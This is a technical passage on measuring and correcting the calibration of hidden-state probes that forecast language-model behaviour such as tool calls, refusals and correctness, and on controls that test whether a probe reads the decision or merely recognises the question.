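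With greedy decoding, every q is 0 or 1 and this ceiling disappears, so any errors come from the probe or the labels. With sampling, researchers can estimate the ceiling by running each prompt K times. If the model calls the tool in a share p̂ of the runs, an unbiased estimate of q(1 − q) is p̂(1 − p̂) × K/(K − 1). For 7 calls in 10 runs, this is 0.233. The average of these values over all prompts estimates the lowest Brier score a pre-generation probe could reach.

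We can also score the probe against p̂ instead of a single outcome. The squared error due to sampling then shrinks to q(1 − q)/K, which is about 0.004 for q = 0.7 and 50 runs. This is a better test of whether the probe has learned the model's tendencies, though a score on single outcomes better reflects what a user will experience.

### What to report

A report on a decision probe should give ROC-AUC, ECE and the Brier score, along with the base rate, the numbers of positive and negative cases, and the Brier score of a predictor that always outputs the base rate. For ECE, it should also state the number of bins, whether they have equal width or hold equal numbers of cases, and which bin includes a score that falls on a boundary. If the model samples its outputs, an estimate of the best achievable performance makes all three scores easier to judge.

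A reliability diagram shows where the probabilities are wrong, which no single number can show. It should include the number of cases in each bin, since a large gap between the predicted and observed rates may be due to chance if the bin has only three prompts.

Each score also needs a confidence interval, usually computed with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new test set of the same size from the original, with replacement, and recomputes the scores a thousand times or more. When prompts come from shared templates, the bootstrap should draw all the prompts from a template together, because near-copies would otherwise make the interval too narrow. A bootstrap interval doesn't remove the upward bias of ECE. To estimate that bias, researchers can draw random outcomes from the probe's probabilities and compute the ECE that a perfectly calibrated probe would get on the same prompts.

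If a paper published the predicted probability, outcome and template for each test prompt, readers could compute any of these scores, with any choice of bins for the calibration error.

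## Why the probabilities come out wrong, and how they are corrected

Log loss is strictly proper, so a probe trained on it should give accurate probabilities. But class weights or a change in the base rate can shift all its predictions up or down, and overfitting can push them towards 0 and 1. The derivations below hold for any yes/no event, including a tool call, but the experiments are all about predicting correctness rather than the model's decisions.

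### Class weights

When calls are rare, some training recipes count each call w times in the loss. Suppose the true probability of a call is q for a given hidden state, and the probe gives p. The expected loss is

−[w q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives wq/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which rearranges to

p/(1 − p) = w × q/(1 − q)

The odds of a call are p/(1 − p), so weighting the calls by w multiplies the learned odds by w. A true probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. With w = 0.25, the learned odds are 1, and the probe outputs a probability of 0.5. Dividing the learned odds by w gives odds of 4 again, which is a probability of 0.8. If a logistic probe fits the data well, the weighting only adds log w to its constant term, so the ranking of examples stays the same.

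A common "balanced" option sets w so that calls and non-calls have equal total weight. If calls make up 10 per cent of the training set, w is 9, and the predictor gives a probability of 0.5 to a prompt whose true probability of a call is 0.1. Discarding non-calls at random until the classes are equal has the same effect.

In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with balanced weights to predict whether a model's multiple-choice answer was wrong, using inputs that describe how the hidden state changes from layer to layer. They measured the error rate among the answers kept, averaged over all levels of coverage (the share of answers kept). For Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, this average was 28.7 per cent with the probe and 50.5 per cent with the model's own probability for its answer.

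That score depends only on ranking, so the weights don't harm it. But if a model gets 20 per cent of its answers wrong, balanced weights make the probe output 50 per cent when the risk of error is 20 per cent. The probe's output therefore needs the odds correction before anyone can treat it as a probability.

### A change in the base rate

By Bayes' rule, the odds of a call given hidden state h are

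[f(h | call) / f(h | no call)] × π/(1 − π)

where π is the base rate and f(h | call) is how common h is among prompts that lead to a call. Suppose the base rate changes to π′, while the hidden states within each class keep the same distribution. The first factor then stays the same, and

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

A score of 0.8 from a probe trained at a base rate of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 4. At a base rate of 0.1, the corrected odds are 4 × (1/9), or 0.44, which is a probability of 0.31. This correction does not change AUC because it keeps the scores in the same order.

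The correction can also make predictions less accurate. Suppose calls become rarer because the new dataset has easier sums, and the probe detects the difference. Its scores then fall along with the call rate, so a score of 0.8 may still mean an 80% chance of a call, and lowering it to 0.31 would introduce an error.

Comparing the mean prediction with the observed call rate on some labelled cases helps to distinguish these situations. Afrin and Shihab prove that the true calibration error is at least as large as the gap between the two, but a gap of zero doesn't guarantee good calibration. In their counterexample, a predictor gives 0.25 to half the cases and 0.75 to the other half. In one dataset the observed rates match these probabilities, and in another the two groups' rates are swapped. The mean prediction and the overall observed rate are 0.5 in both datasets, but the calibration error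 is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

### Overfitting

With more inputs than training examples, a probe can usually give every call a positive sum and every non-call a negative one. Doubling all the weights and the constant then doubles every sum, which moves each training probability closer to its label and lowers the loss. For example, a call with a sum of 2 has a probability of 0.88. Doubling the sum raises the probability to 0.98, and multiplying it by five raises the probability to 0.99995. Without a penalty on large weights, the optimiser therefore keeps increasing them until training stops. On new prompts, some sums have the wrong sign, and the large weights push those probabilities towards the wrong label.

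The L2 penalty prevents this, because beyond some point larger weights add more to the penalty than they remove from the loss. Stopping training early has a similar effect. A penalty that is too strong causes the opposite problem and keeps every prediction close to the base rate. Log loss or the Brier score on validation data can reveal either error, but AUC can't.

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) prove in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that having many more examples than inputs doesn't fully eliminate logistic regression's overconfidence, even when a logistic model generated the data. Intuitively, errors in the estimated weights make the weighted sums vary in ways unrelated to the outcome.

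Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, found severe miscalibration in probes that predict whether a supplied medical answer is correct. They trained the probes on 400 exam questions, each paired with one right and one wrong answer, using four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They then tested the probes on other questions in four writing styles, from textbook prose to internet slang. The average AUC was 0.775 in the textbook style, but the average ECE across all models and styles was 0.341.

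Right and wrong answers were equally common in training and testing, so class weights and base rates can't explain the error. The most likely cause is overfitting, since the probes had only 800 training examples and a hidden state in Llama 3 8B, one of the four models, has 4,096 numbers. Some of the error may come from writing style, because the training examples were all textbook prose. For one model, the best threshold for separating right from wrong answers ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style.

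### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

These methods replace the probe's probability p with a corrected value that depends only on p. The formulas use the logistic function, σ, and the log odds, logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). For a logistic probe, the log odds are its weighted sum.

**Temperature scaling** divides the log odds by a positive number T:

p′ = σ(logit(p)/T)

With T = 2, a prediction of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a prediction of 0.1 becomes 0.25. A T above 1 therefore reduces overconfidence. A prediction of 0.5 never changes, and every other prediction stays on the same side of 0.5. According to *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), no other linear calibration method always leaves the classifier's favoured outcome unchanged. Temperature scaling can't undo a class weight, because that would require moving predictions across 0.5.

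**Platt scaling** adds a constant:

p′ = σ(a × logit(p) + b)

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that Platt scaling differs from temperature scaling only by adding b. With a = 1, setting b = −log w undoes a class weight of w, and setting b = log(1/9), or about −2.2, corrects for a change in base rate from 0.5 to 0.1. A value of a below 1 reduces overconfidence.

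**Isotonic regression** assumes only that the true probability never falls as the score rises. It sorts the cases by score and, wherever a lower-scoring group has a higher event rate than the next group, merges the two and gives them their average rate. For the ten calculator prompts in the previous section, the result is:

| Original probability | Prompts | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.30 | 3 | 0 |
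| 0.40 to 0.55 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 to 0.85 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 2 | 1 |

On these ten prompts, the correction lowers the Brier score from 0.174 to 0.117 and makes the calibration look perfect. But it assigns some calls a probability of 0 based on only three prompts, and others a probability of 1 based on only two.

All these methods need labelled examples that the probe didn't train on. An overfitted probe puts every training example on the correct side of 0.5, so fitting T on those examples gives a value below 1, which makes the overconfidence worse. The final test needs another set of examples, used neither to train the probe nor to correct its probabilities.

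Temperature scaling estimates one number and Platt scaling two, so a few dozen examples may be enough if they include both outcomes. Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve but needs much more data. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), which corrects language models' confidence in their answers, fits isotonic regression on 12,000 to 15,000 examples.

Mishra and colleagues fitted each correction on only about 100 statements. Platt scaling lowered the average ECE from 0.341 to 0.135, while isotonic regression lowered it only to 0.234, which they attribute to overfitting. With ten bins and about 100 test statements, even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of around 0.10, so Platt scaling may have removed most of the real error. For the same reason, 0.05, a conventional limit for good calibration, is too strict here. They note that 15 of the 16 combinations of model and style still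 exceeded it after Platt scaling.

None of these corrections can fix a poor ranking. Temperature scaling never changes the order of the cases, Platt scaling preserves it if a is positive, and isotonic regression can create ties but never reverses the order of two cases. If a probe's scores carry no information about the outcome, the best correction assigns every case the base rate.

They also can't separate cases with the same score, such as the previous section's calculator and search requests, which all got 0.7 despite different call rates. Fixing this requires a separate correction for each tool.

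*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) reports that corrections fitted on validation data also work on new data of the same kind. Afrin and Shihab prove that, for other data, no method can guarantee good calibration without new labels or further assumptions. They consider a new dataset in which all cases look identical. The unlabelled data would be the same whether the event rate was 25 per cent or 75 per cent, so any probability the method gives will be wrong by at least 0.25 for at least one of those rates.

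### Training on Brier loss or cross-entropy

Log loss, also known as cross-entropy, is the usual training loss, but a probe can minimise the Brier score instead. Both reward accurate probabilities, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough probe they lead to the same predictions. They differ in how strongly each mistake pulls on the weights. For a logistic probe with weighted sum z, the slope of the loss with respect to z is

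cross-entropy: p − y

Brier: 2(p − y) × p(1 − p)

If the probe gives an event a probability of 0.99 and the event doesn't happen, the slope of the loss with respect to the probe's logit is 0.99 for cross-entropy and about 0.02 for Brier loss. Training with Brier loss is therefore less sensitive to mislabelled examples, but slower to correct a confident mistake.

Radharapu and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a language model's verdict on a pair of answers is correct. They used Brier loss without the logistic function, taking the weighted sum itself as the probability and clipping it to the range from 0 to 1. This amounts to linear regression, and it keeps the weights from growing endlessly. A sum of 1.5 for a correct verdict counts as an error, so increasing the weights eventually raises the loss.

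They compared the two losses on three models. These are the ECEs for Llama 70B:

| Test set | Brier loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference (training benchmark) | 0.037 | 0.164 |
| PPE Correctness (training benchmark) | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| JudgeBench | 0.062 | 0.218 |
| RewardBench | 0.120 | 0.065 |

For the other two models, Brier loss also did better in five of six comparisons outside RewardBench, and cross-entropy again did better on RewardBench.

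The probes were trained for ten passes through 4,000 examples, so those trained with cross-entropy may have overfitted, and a temperature fitted on held-out data might have corrected their probabilities. This result therefore doesn't show that cross-entropy is a worse loss in general. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* trained probes with cross-entropy, kept the version with the lowest validation loss, and reached an ECE of 0.044 without recalibration.

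### Are the judge probes cautious?

Radharapu and colleagues also compared their Brier-trained probes with the judges' verbalized confidence. For Llama 8B, the probe had a lower ECE than verbalized confidence on PPE Correctness (0.075 versus 0.174) but a higher one on RewardBench (0.145 versus 0.038).

The paper explains that the probe is conservative, while RewardBench is easy enough for the judge's overconfidence to look accurate. The figures support the explanation for the judge's stated confidence. On PPE Correctness, PPE Preference and JudgeBench, adding the ECE of Llama 8B's stated confidence to its accuracy gives about 0.74 each time. Its accuracy on RewardBench is also 0.74. It seems to state roughly the same average confidence on all four benchmarks, which happens to match its accuracy on RewardBench.

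For the probe, a change in the base rate is a simpler explanation than caution. Roughly 57 per cent of Llama 8B's verdicts were right in the training mix, compared with 74 per cent in RewardBench. A probe that gave every RewardBench verdict a probability of 0.57 would have an ECE of 0.17, close to the observed 0.145. Correcting the odds for the new base rate would raise 0.57 to 0.74 and 0.70 to 0.84.

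The change in base rate doesn't fully explain the calibration errors. Llama 70B's accuracy rose from roughly 66 to 89 per cent, but its probe's ECE on RewardBench was only 0.067. The probe must have given higher scores to many of the easier verdicts, so the full odds correction would overshoot. A few dozen labelled RewardBench verdicts would be enough to estimate how large a shift each probe needs.

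Radharapu and colleagues recommend the probe's cautious scores for safety-critical uses. But if the scores are low because of the base rate, the probe could be overconfident on a dataset harder than its training mix.

### Probes against recalibrated confidence

A probe is trained on labelled outcomes, so it learns how often the model is right. The model's own confidence usually hasn't been adjusted to match those outcomes, so a fair comparison requires recalibrating it first. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) compares the probability the model gave to its chosen option on MMLU with the outputs of several probes, including one that used the hidden states at the answer token. It recalibrates all of them with isotonic regression.

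| Model | ECE of output probability, before → after | ECE of probe, before → after | AUC of output probability | AUC of probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.124 → 0.022 | 0.029 → 0.027 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.258 → 0.013 | 0.033 → 0.026 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.093 → 0.024 | 0.035 → 0.031 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.196 → 0.021 | 0.038 → 0.028 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Before recalibration, the probe looks far better calibrated than the output probability on all four models. Afterwards, the output probability has a slightly lower ECE on each, but these differences mean little because sampling noise alone produces an ECE of around 0.02 on test sets of this size (about 2,800 questions each). The probe's remaining advantage is its better ranking on Qwen3-8B, which no recalibration of the output probability could match.

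*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* uses probes to predict whether a model's forecast of a news event will turn out to be right. The main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, was overconfident, and forecasts it gave a 93 per cent chance came true 70 per cent of the time. A probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. Because their AUCs were almost equal, at 0.756 and 0.758, recalibrating the stated confidence might have removed most of the gap in ECE. Calibration also depended on the type of probe. Attention probes ranked forecasts well but were overconfident. Covariance probes, which use how pairs of features vary together across tokens, ranked them equally well and were better calibrated.

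For mathematics, the same study did include recalibrated baselines. It trained probes on one set of problems and tested them on competition problems. For the standard Qwen3-8B, the probe had an ECE of 0.083, against 0.270 for the best recalibrated baseline. For a version trained to state its confidence accurately, recalibrated stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). The probe still ranked answers best on both models.

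### Carrying a correction to another domain

Afrin and Shihab tested how well corrections transfer between domains such as mathematics, coding and summarisation. They used the confidence that language models state when they judge whether an answer is correct, without any probes. They fitted each correction on 24 labelled items from one domain and applied it to another, or fitted it on 16 items from the new domain itself. The main experiment covered 448 combinations of judge, old domain and new domain:

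| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Cases made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, old domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt, old domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic, old domain | −0.078 | 33% |
| Platt, old domain, plus estimated base-rate correction | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature, new domain | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt, new domain | −0.136 | 12% |

Platt scaling probably transfers worse than temperature scaling because its constant b carries over the old domain's base rate. In a fifth of the fits, the multiplier a was almost zero, so the correction gave nearly every answer the old base rate as its probability.

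The base-rate correction estimated the new base rate from unlabelled scores. It improved the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214 in simulations where only the base rate changed. It failed on the real domains, where the relationship between score and correctness probably changed too.

The best correction lowered the average Brier score from 0.414 to about 0.243, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. Much of the improvement may come from pulling wildly overconfident scores towards 0.5.

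Reusing Platt scaling fitted on the old domain was riskier for better judges. For four newer models, whose scores averaged 0.299 before correction, it made 55 per cent of cases worse. Fitting it on 16 labels from the new domain instead lowered the score by 0.118 on average, to well below 0.25.

Afrin and Shihab also devised a statistical test for whether an old correction has failed in a new domain. In simulations based on their data, it detected only 13 per cent of the failures even with 1,024 labels. Labels from the new domain are more useful for fitting a new correction than for testing the old one.

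## Is the probe reading the decision or recognising the question?

A probe can rank cases well and give accurate probabilities while detecting only which question the model received. Suppose a model works through two sums ten times each, with random sampling, and a probe reads a hidden state partway through each response. Suppose also that the probe has learned only to tell hard sums from easy ones.

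| Sum | Runs with a calculator call | Runs without | Probe's score on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,817 × 362 | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 12 + 7 | 1 | 9 | 0.1 |

The ten calls and ten non-calls form 100 pairs. In 81 pairs the call comes from the multiplication and the non-call from the addition, and the probe ranks all of these correctly. In 18 pairs both runs come from the same problem, so their scores tie and each pair counts as half. The probe gets the one remaining pair wrong. The expected calibration error is 0, and the pooled ROC-AUC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, although the AUC within each problem is 0.5.

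These scores forecast calculator use on the two sums well, but they are not evidence that the hidden state contains a decision, because anyone could produce them by looking at the size of the numbers. In a real dataset, the outcome might instead be predictable from the question's topic, its difficulty, or a phrase that happens to go with one outcome.

A pre-generation probe always has a within-question AUC of 0.5, because every run of a prompt starts from the same hidden state. The nearest equivalent to a within-question comparison is to compare prompts that differ as little as possible, as Wu and colleagues did when they kept a request fixed and deleted a tool from the list.

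The gap between pooled and within-group scores also appears in real data. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B families of four physics problems that differ only in an irrelevant detail. One family asks for a kinetic energy and mentions the area of the laboratory floor. The model answered correctly every time, but the probability it gave the correct answer was 2.8 times lower when the floor was 80 square metres than when it was 10. Their probe predicts this sensitivity rather than the model's decision or whether its answer is correct. A family counts as sensitive if changing the detail can cut the correct answer's probability by a factor of at least 1.65.

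On 15 new families, the probe had an AUC of 0.82. Five of these families contained a distracting number in the same units as the answer, and ten restated a quantity in other units, such as 200 W as 0.2 kW. The AUC was only 0.67 within the first group and 0.69 within the second. This means that when a sensitive family was paired with an insensitive one, the probe ranked 26 of the 28 pairs correctly if the two came from different groups, but only 15 of the 22 if they came from the same group. The probe gave higher scores to the families with restated quantities, which were also more often sensitive (8 of 10, compared with 2 of the other 5). With so few families, the true within-group AUCs could be much higher or lower.

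### Baselines that see only the text

The simplest control is to train a classifier on the words of the prompt, using the same labels and the same split. A common choice is TF-IDF, which gives each word in a prompt the weight

(times the word appears in the prompt) × log(number of prompts / number of prompts containing the word)

If "multiply" appears once in a prompt and in 50 of 1,000 prompts, its weight in that prompt is log(1,000/50), or about 3. A word that appears in every prompt gets a weight of 0. A logistic regression then predicts the outcome from these weights. A probe that does no better than this regression may be using only the vocabulary of the question.

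The most careful test of this kind for a real decision is Kazei's comparison of refusals with wrong answers. All 147 of Qwen3-1.7B's refusals were on questions about events after the model's training cutoff. Nearly all of those questions name a year, so a classifier could do well by looking for recent dates. Kazei used four baselines: TF-IDF, a set of numeric text features, those features plus the subject area, and all of these plus the expected difficulty. The probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than TF-IDF, the strongest of the four. When Kazei kept only the questions about events after the cutoff, the lead grew to 9.6 points, so the date can't explain the lead.

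On the same test, the refusal probe for Llama 3.2 3B led by only 2.2 points, which is within the variation between test folds. This model refused 97.5 per cent of the post-cutoff questions that it didn't answer correctly, so a text classifier that detects the recent date leaves little for a probe to add. On two general trivia datasets, where no such cue predicts refusals, a refusal probe for the same model led by 18 and 25 points. A small lead can therefore mean that the behaviour follows a visible cue, rather than that the hidden states lack the information.

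Kazei's baselines leave out a strong predictor of refusal, the model's own first token. In a sample of 30 refusals and 30 wrong answers on post-cutoff questions, all the refusals and 3 of the wrong answers began with a typical refusal opening such as "As". Predicting refusal from that token alone would be right in 95 per cent of these cases. The probe's balanced accuracy, which weights refusals and wrong answers equally, was 87 per cent on the full dataset. The samples differ, but the probe may not outperform the first token, even though it outperforms baselines that use the prompt.

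How much hidden states improve on text for predicting correctness depends on the model. On PopQA, one of the trivia datasets, Kazei's correctness probe beat the best text baseline by 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B and by 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. Kazei warns that leads of a point or two mean little, because the probe's score is the best from 29 layers, while the baseline's is the best from only four classifiers.

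The text baseline also needs a capable classifier. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained correctness probes on 144,000 chains of thought from each of two Qwen3 models. These probes can score a chain of thought at any step, but the AUCs below are for completed chains. The text baseline used eleven features, such as how often the model checked or backtracked, where the final answer appeared, and how long the sentences were.

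| Predictor of correctness | AUC, 4B model | AUC, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Text features, boosted trees | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Text features, logistic regression | 0.755 | 0.738 |

Before the tests, Subhnil and colleagues decided that only a lead of at least 0.05 would count as evidence that a probe uses information in the hidden states. The probe's lead over the boosted trees, which can combine features nonlinearly, was about 0.035, reliably above zero but below that threshold. With logistic regression as the baseline, the lead would have been 0.059 and 0.071, and the probe would have passed. None of the eleven features describes the mathematics itself, so a better text-based predictor might narrow the gap further.

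*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) compared a probe with several predictors that read only the text. Each predicted whether Ouro-RLTT, a model that passes each token through its 48 layers four times, would answer a logic question correctly. After 48 tokens of reasoning, and only in responses that had not yet stated an answer, the probe had an AUC of 0.758. TF-IDF on the same tokens scored 0.641, but DeBERTa, a language model often used to classify text, scored 0.770 after training on the task. Another language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 0.552. The test contained only 45 wrong answers, and when Kirin changed the rule for deciding which of a response's stated answers counted, DeBERTa fell to 0.523. Whether a probe appears to outperform the text can depend on which text predictor it is compared with, so it is worth trying more than one.

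### The model's own uncertainty

Even if a probe beats every text reader, it may only be detecting that the model is unsure. The output probabilities already show this. Their entropy is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is 0 when one token has all the probability, and largest when all tokens are equally likely. Entropy comes from the same pass through the model as the hidden states, so it costs almost nothing extra.

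Raw entropy isn't the probability of a particular event, so to compare it fairly with the probe, researchers can train a small classifier on entropy using the probe's labels. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar did this on 135 physics families, 70 of them sensitive. They also built a baseline from nine measurements, including entropy, prompt length and the probability of the correct answer. The last column gives the share of sensitive families that each predictor missed when it wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the others.

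| Predictor of sensitivity | AUC | Brier | ECE | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.760 | 0.204 | 0.104 | 71% |
| Fitted entropy | 0.727 | 0.214 | 0.091 | 64% |
| Nine measurements | 0.705 | 0.229 | 0.106 | 86% |
| Nine measurements plus hidden states | 0.772 | 0.224 | 0.171 | 71% |

A paired bootstrap compared the probe with entropy by scoring both on the same resampled families each time and recording the difference. This removes variation from some samples being easier for both predictors. The probe's lead of 0.033 had a 95 per cent interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so the data don't show which is better. The comparison also slightly favours the probe, because its layer was the best of 28 and its input was an average over all four versions of a problem. A probe that used a single version scored 0.747.

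The probe has a better Brier score than entropy but a worse ECE, and neither difference means much. With ten bins and 135 cases, even a perfectly calibrated predictor would have an ECE of about 0.085 if its probabilities were evenly spread. The Brier scores differ by only 0.010, and both are much further than that from the 0.25 a base-rate predictor would get.

If TF-IDF, which scored 0.651, had been the only baseline, the probe would have appeared to lead by 0.11. For this reason, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar recommend comparing the probe with a fitted uncertainty measure by default.

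The researchers conclude from the probe's mistakes that it detects the type of problem well but the closeness of the numbers poorly. For example, it gave a problem about momentum and velocity a 0.998 probability of being sensitive, but the problem was stable. The problem had the same form as sensitive ones, but a distracting number tends to disturb the model when it is close to the answer, and this one wasn't. The researchers kept each family, meaning all versions of a problem, on the same side of each split. However, 71 per cent of the held-out families shared a broader template with families in the training set, so a probe could do well on this test by recognising templates.

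### Difficulty

Hard questions lead to more wrong answers, and plausibly to more tool calls and refusals. In the physics data, a probe trained to predict correctness predicted sensitivity with an AUC of 0.766, slightly better than the probe trained to predict sensitivity. When Mishra, Sharma and Kumar removed the part of the sensitivity probe's score that correctness could explain, the remaining score had an AUC of 0.738, so difficulty accounts for only a little of that probe's performance on this data.

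This kind of removal is a regression. Let z be the log odds from the probe, and fit

z = a + b₁ × (first control) + b₂ × (second control) + … + r

The remainder r is the part of the score that the controls can't account for linearly, and its AUC measures how well that part ranks the cases. Subhnil and colleagues controlled for the length of the reasoning, the problem's difficulty, its source, the length of the answer and whether the answer was a number. The AUC for correctness fell from 0.81 to 0.73 for the 4B model and to 0.72 for the 8B one, so a good part of the ranking doesn't come from these five variables. The remaining AUC can be too high, because the method leaves nonlinear effects of difficulty in the score, or too low, because it also removes any real information about the outcome that varies with length.

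The other approach includes question difficulty in the baseline and measures how much adding the hidden states improves its predictions. Kirin did this for correctness on 1,164 new logic questions, with the analysis fixed in advance. The baseline combined the probabilities of the tokens written so far with six facts about the question, such as the number of steps in the proof.

| Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|
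| Token probabilities | 0.530 |
| Token probabilities and question facts | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

The hidden states appear to add 0.153 when the baseline leaves out the question facts. When the baseline includes them, the gain is 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Whether the interval excluded zero depended on the random order in which the software split the questions, and it did so in 16 of 31 repetitions. The baseline is somewhat generous because one of the six facts is which option is correct, which nobody would know for a new question.

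Kirin also found an easily made error in the earlier combined predictor, which compressed 24,576 hidden-state numbers and a handful of baseline features together into a few dimensions. The baseline features kept only about 0.01 per cent of the weight, so the predictor was in effect the probe alone. Compressing only the hidden states and then adding the baseline features fixes this.

### Two outcomes on the same question

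Researchers can't list every feature of a question that predicts the outcome. Comparing two runs of the same question avoids this problem because the topic, wording and difficulty are identical.

Kirin paired correct and incorrect responses to the same logic question and checked which one the probe scored higher after 48 tokens. On held-out questions, the probe scored the correct response higher in 74 per cent of 73 pairs, with an interval of 64 to 83 per cent. The baseline, which used token probabilities and question facts, did so in 52 per cent. The probe therefore detects something about the particular response, although it adds little in comparisons between questions.

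The difference the probe detects between responses is also visible in the text, since TF-IDF on the same 48 tokens picked the correct response in 75 per cent of the pairs. Both methods may be detecting how soon a response reaches its answer. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the incorrect response usually reached its answer first. The probe was right in 76 per cent of the pairs where this happened and in 52 per cent of the others. Comparing responses to the same question rules out the question as an explanation, but the probe may still depend on a visible feature of the response.

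The result also hasn't held up elsewhere. On grade-school mathematics problems the probe favoured the correct response in 53 per cent of 253 pairs, and on a related model in 57 per cent of 102 pairs, but the intervals for both figures include 50 per cent. A model that is nearly always right on a dataset produces few pairs with one right and one wrong response, so the test needs questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

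The equivalent for tool calls would be to sample each prompt many times, keep the prompts that only sometimes lead to a call, and test a probe partway through the reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues' high scores for tool calls come from comparing different prompts. Their steering experiments show that shifting the hidden states along a direction can change the decision, but not whether the probe's score contains information beyond what is in the question.

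### Asking a model for the forecast

A probe may also be unnecessary if the model can predict its own behaviour when asked. The question has to be asked in a separate copy of the conversation, because asking can change what the model does, as Cheng and colleagues found for tool calls.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested self-prediction on ethical dilemmas with two options. They let each model reason about a dilemma ten times and averaged the probabilities it gave to the options. Then they asked it to predict its eventual choice without reasoning. A third condition asked for an immediate decision, to check whether the "prediction" was just the model's first impulse. They measured the distance between the distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

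KL(p‖p′) = Σ p log(p/p′)

Suppose a model chooses option A 80 per cent of the time after reasoning and 40 per cent of the time without reasoning, and predicts that it will choose A 70 per cent of the time after reasoning. The divergence from the reasoned choice is 0.03 for the prediction and 0.33 for the choice without reasoning. On average, GPT 5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its choices without reasoning were.

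Across the full set of tasks, models also predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.02). This comparison is the useful control, because another language model can guess a typical answer from general knowledge. But the other models weren't trained on the target model's past behaviour, and such training might remove the difference. The experiments included no probes, so they can't show whether a probe would beat self-prediction.

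*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Stickland, 2026) shows how much training can help a model predict behaviour from text. One of the paper's targets is rerun consistency, the chance that a model gives the same answer if it runs again. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 estimated this chance from Qwen3.5-2B's transcripts, and their estimates had rank correlations of 0.22 and 0.27 with the truth, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect ordering. A copy of Qwen3.5-2B trained on transcripts with known consistency reached 0.74. An untrained reader is therefore a weak control, and beating one doesn't show that the text lacks the information. In the physics data, an untrained language-model judge also did poorly, with an AUC of 0.48 for sensitivity compared with 0.65 for TF-IDF.

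Levy and colleagues also varied the training and input of the forecaster for a second model, OLMo-3-7B-Think:

| Forecaster of rerun consistency | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Copy of OLMo, retrained on whole transcripts | 0.568 |
| Copy of OLMo, weights frozen, whole transcripts | 0.475 |
| Same design from random weights, whole transcripts | 0.477 |
| Copy of OLMo, retrained on prompts only | 0.348 |

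The frozen version is a probe, since only the small network on top of the hidden states is trained. It did no better than a network trained from random weights on the text alone. The prompt by itself was also enough for fairly good predictions, which a forecaster could make by recognising the question.

Their second target is how much the answer would change if part of the prompt were missing. They state that forecasts of both targets get substantially worse without the reasoning text. But for this second target, removing only the reasoning lowered the correlation from 0.723 to 0.714, so the prompt and answer supplied nearly all of the useful information.

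### Shuffled labels

Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels can expose leakage between training and test data, or a high score that comes from picking the best of many layers. It can't show that a probe reads the decision, because shuffling also breaks the links between the outcome and the topic, wording or difficulty, so a probe that detects only the topic will still easily outscore probes trained on shuffled labels.

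Shuffled scores are still worth reporting because they don't always fall to chance. In a separate experiment, Kirin trained probes to pick the best of several finished answers, where guessing is right 28 per cent of the time. Probes trained on shuffled labels were right 33 to 42 per cent of the time, for reasons Kirin couldn't find. At layer 8 on the first pass through the network, the probe trained on the real labels was right 40 per cent of the time, which is 12 points above guessing but only 6 above its shuffled control. Each control used only one shuffle, so even the 6-point gap is uncertain.

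In *Confidence Without Cause*, the probe had an AUC of 0.750 when predicting sensitivity in areas of physics absent from its training data. But 1,000 shuffles of the labels gave an average AUC of 0.734, when it should be about 0.5. The paper elsewhere lists 0.734 as the probe's score in the domain test, so the shuffled figure may be a reporting error. If it is correct, something other than the labels is producing the high scores.

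### When matching a text baseline is good enough

A probe that only matches a text baseline can still be useful, because it needs little computation and is available early. The model has already computed the hidden states, and a linear probe adds only a single weighted sum. A fine-tuned text reader needs a second network, and measuring how often repeated answers agree takes several full runs of the model.

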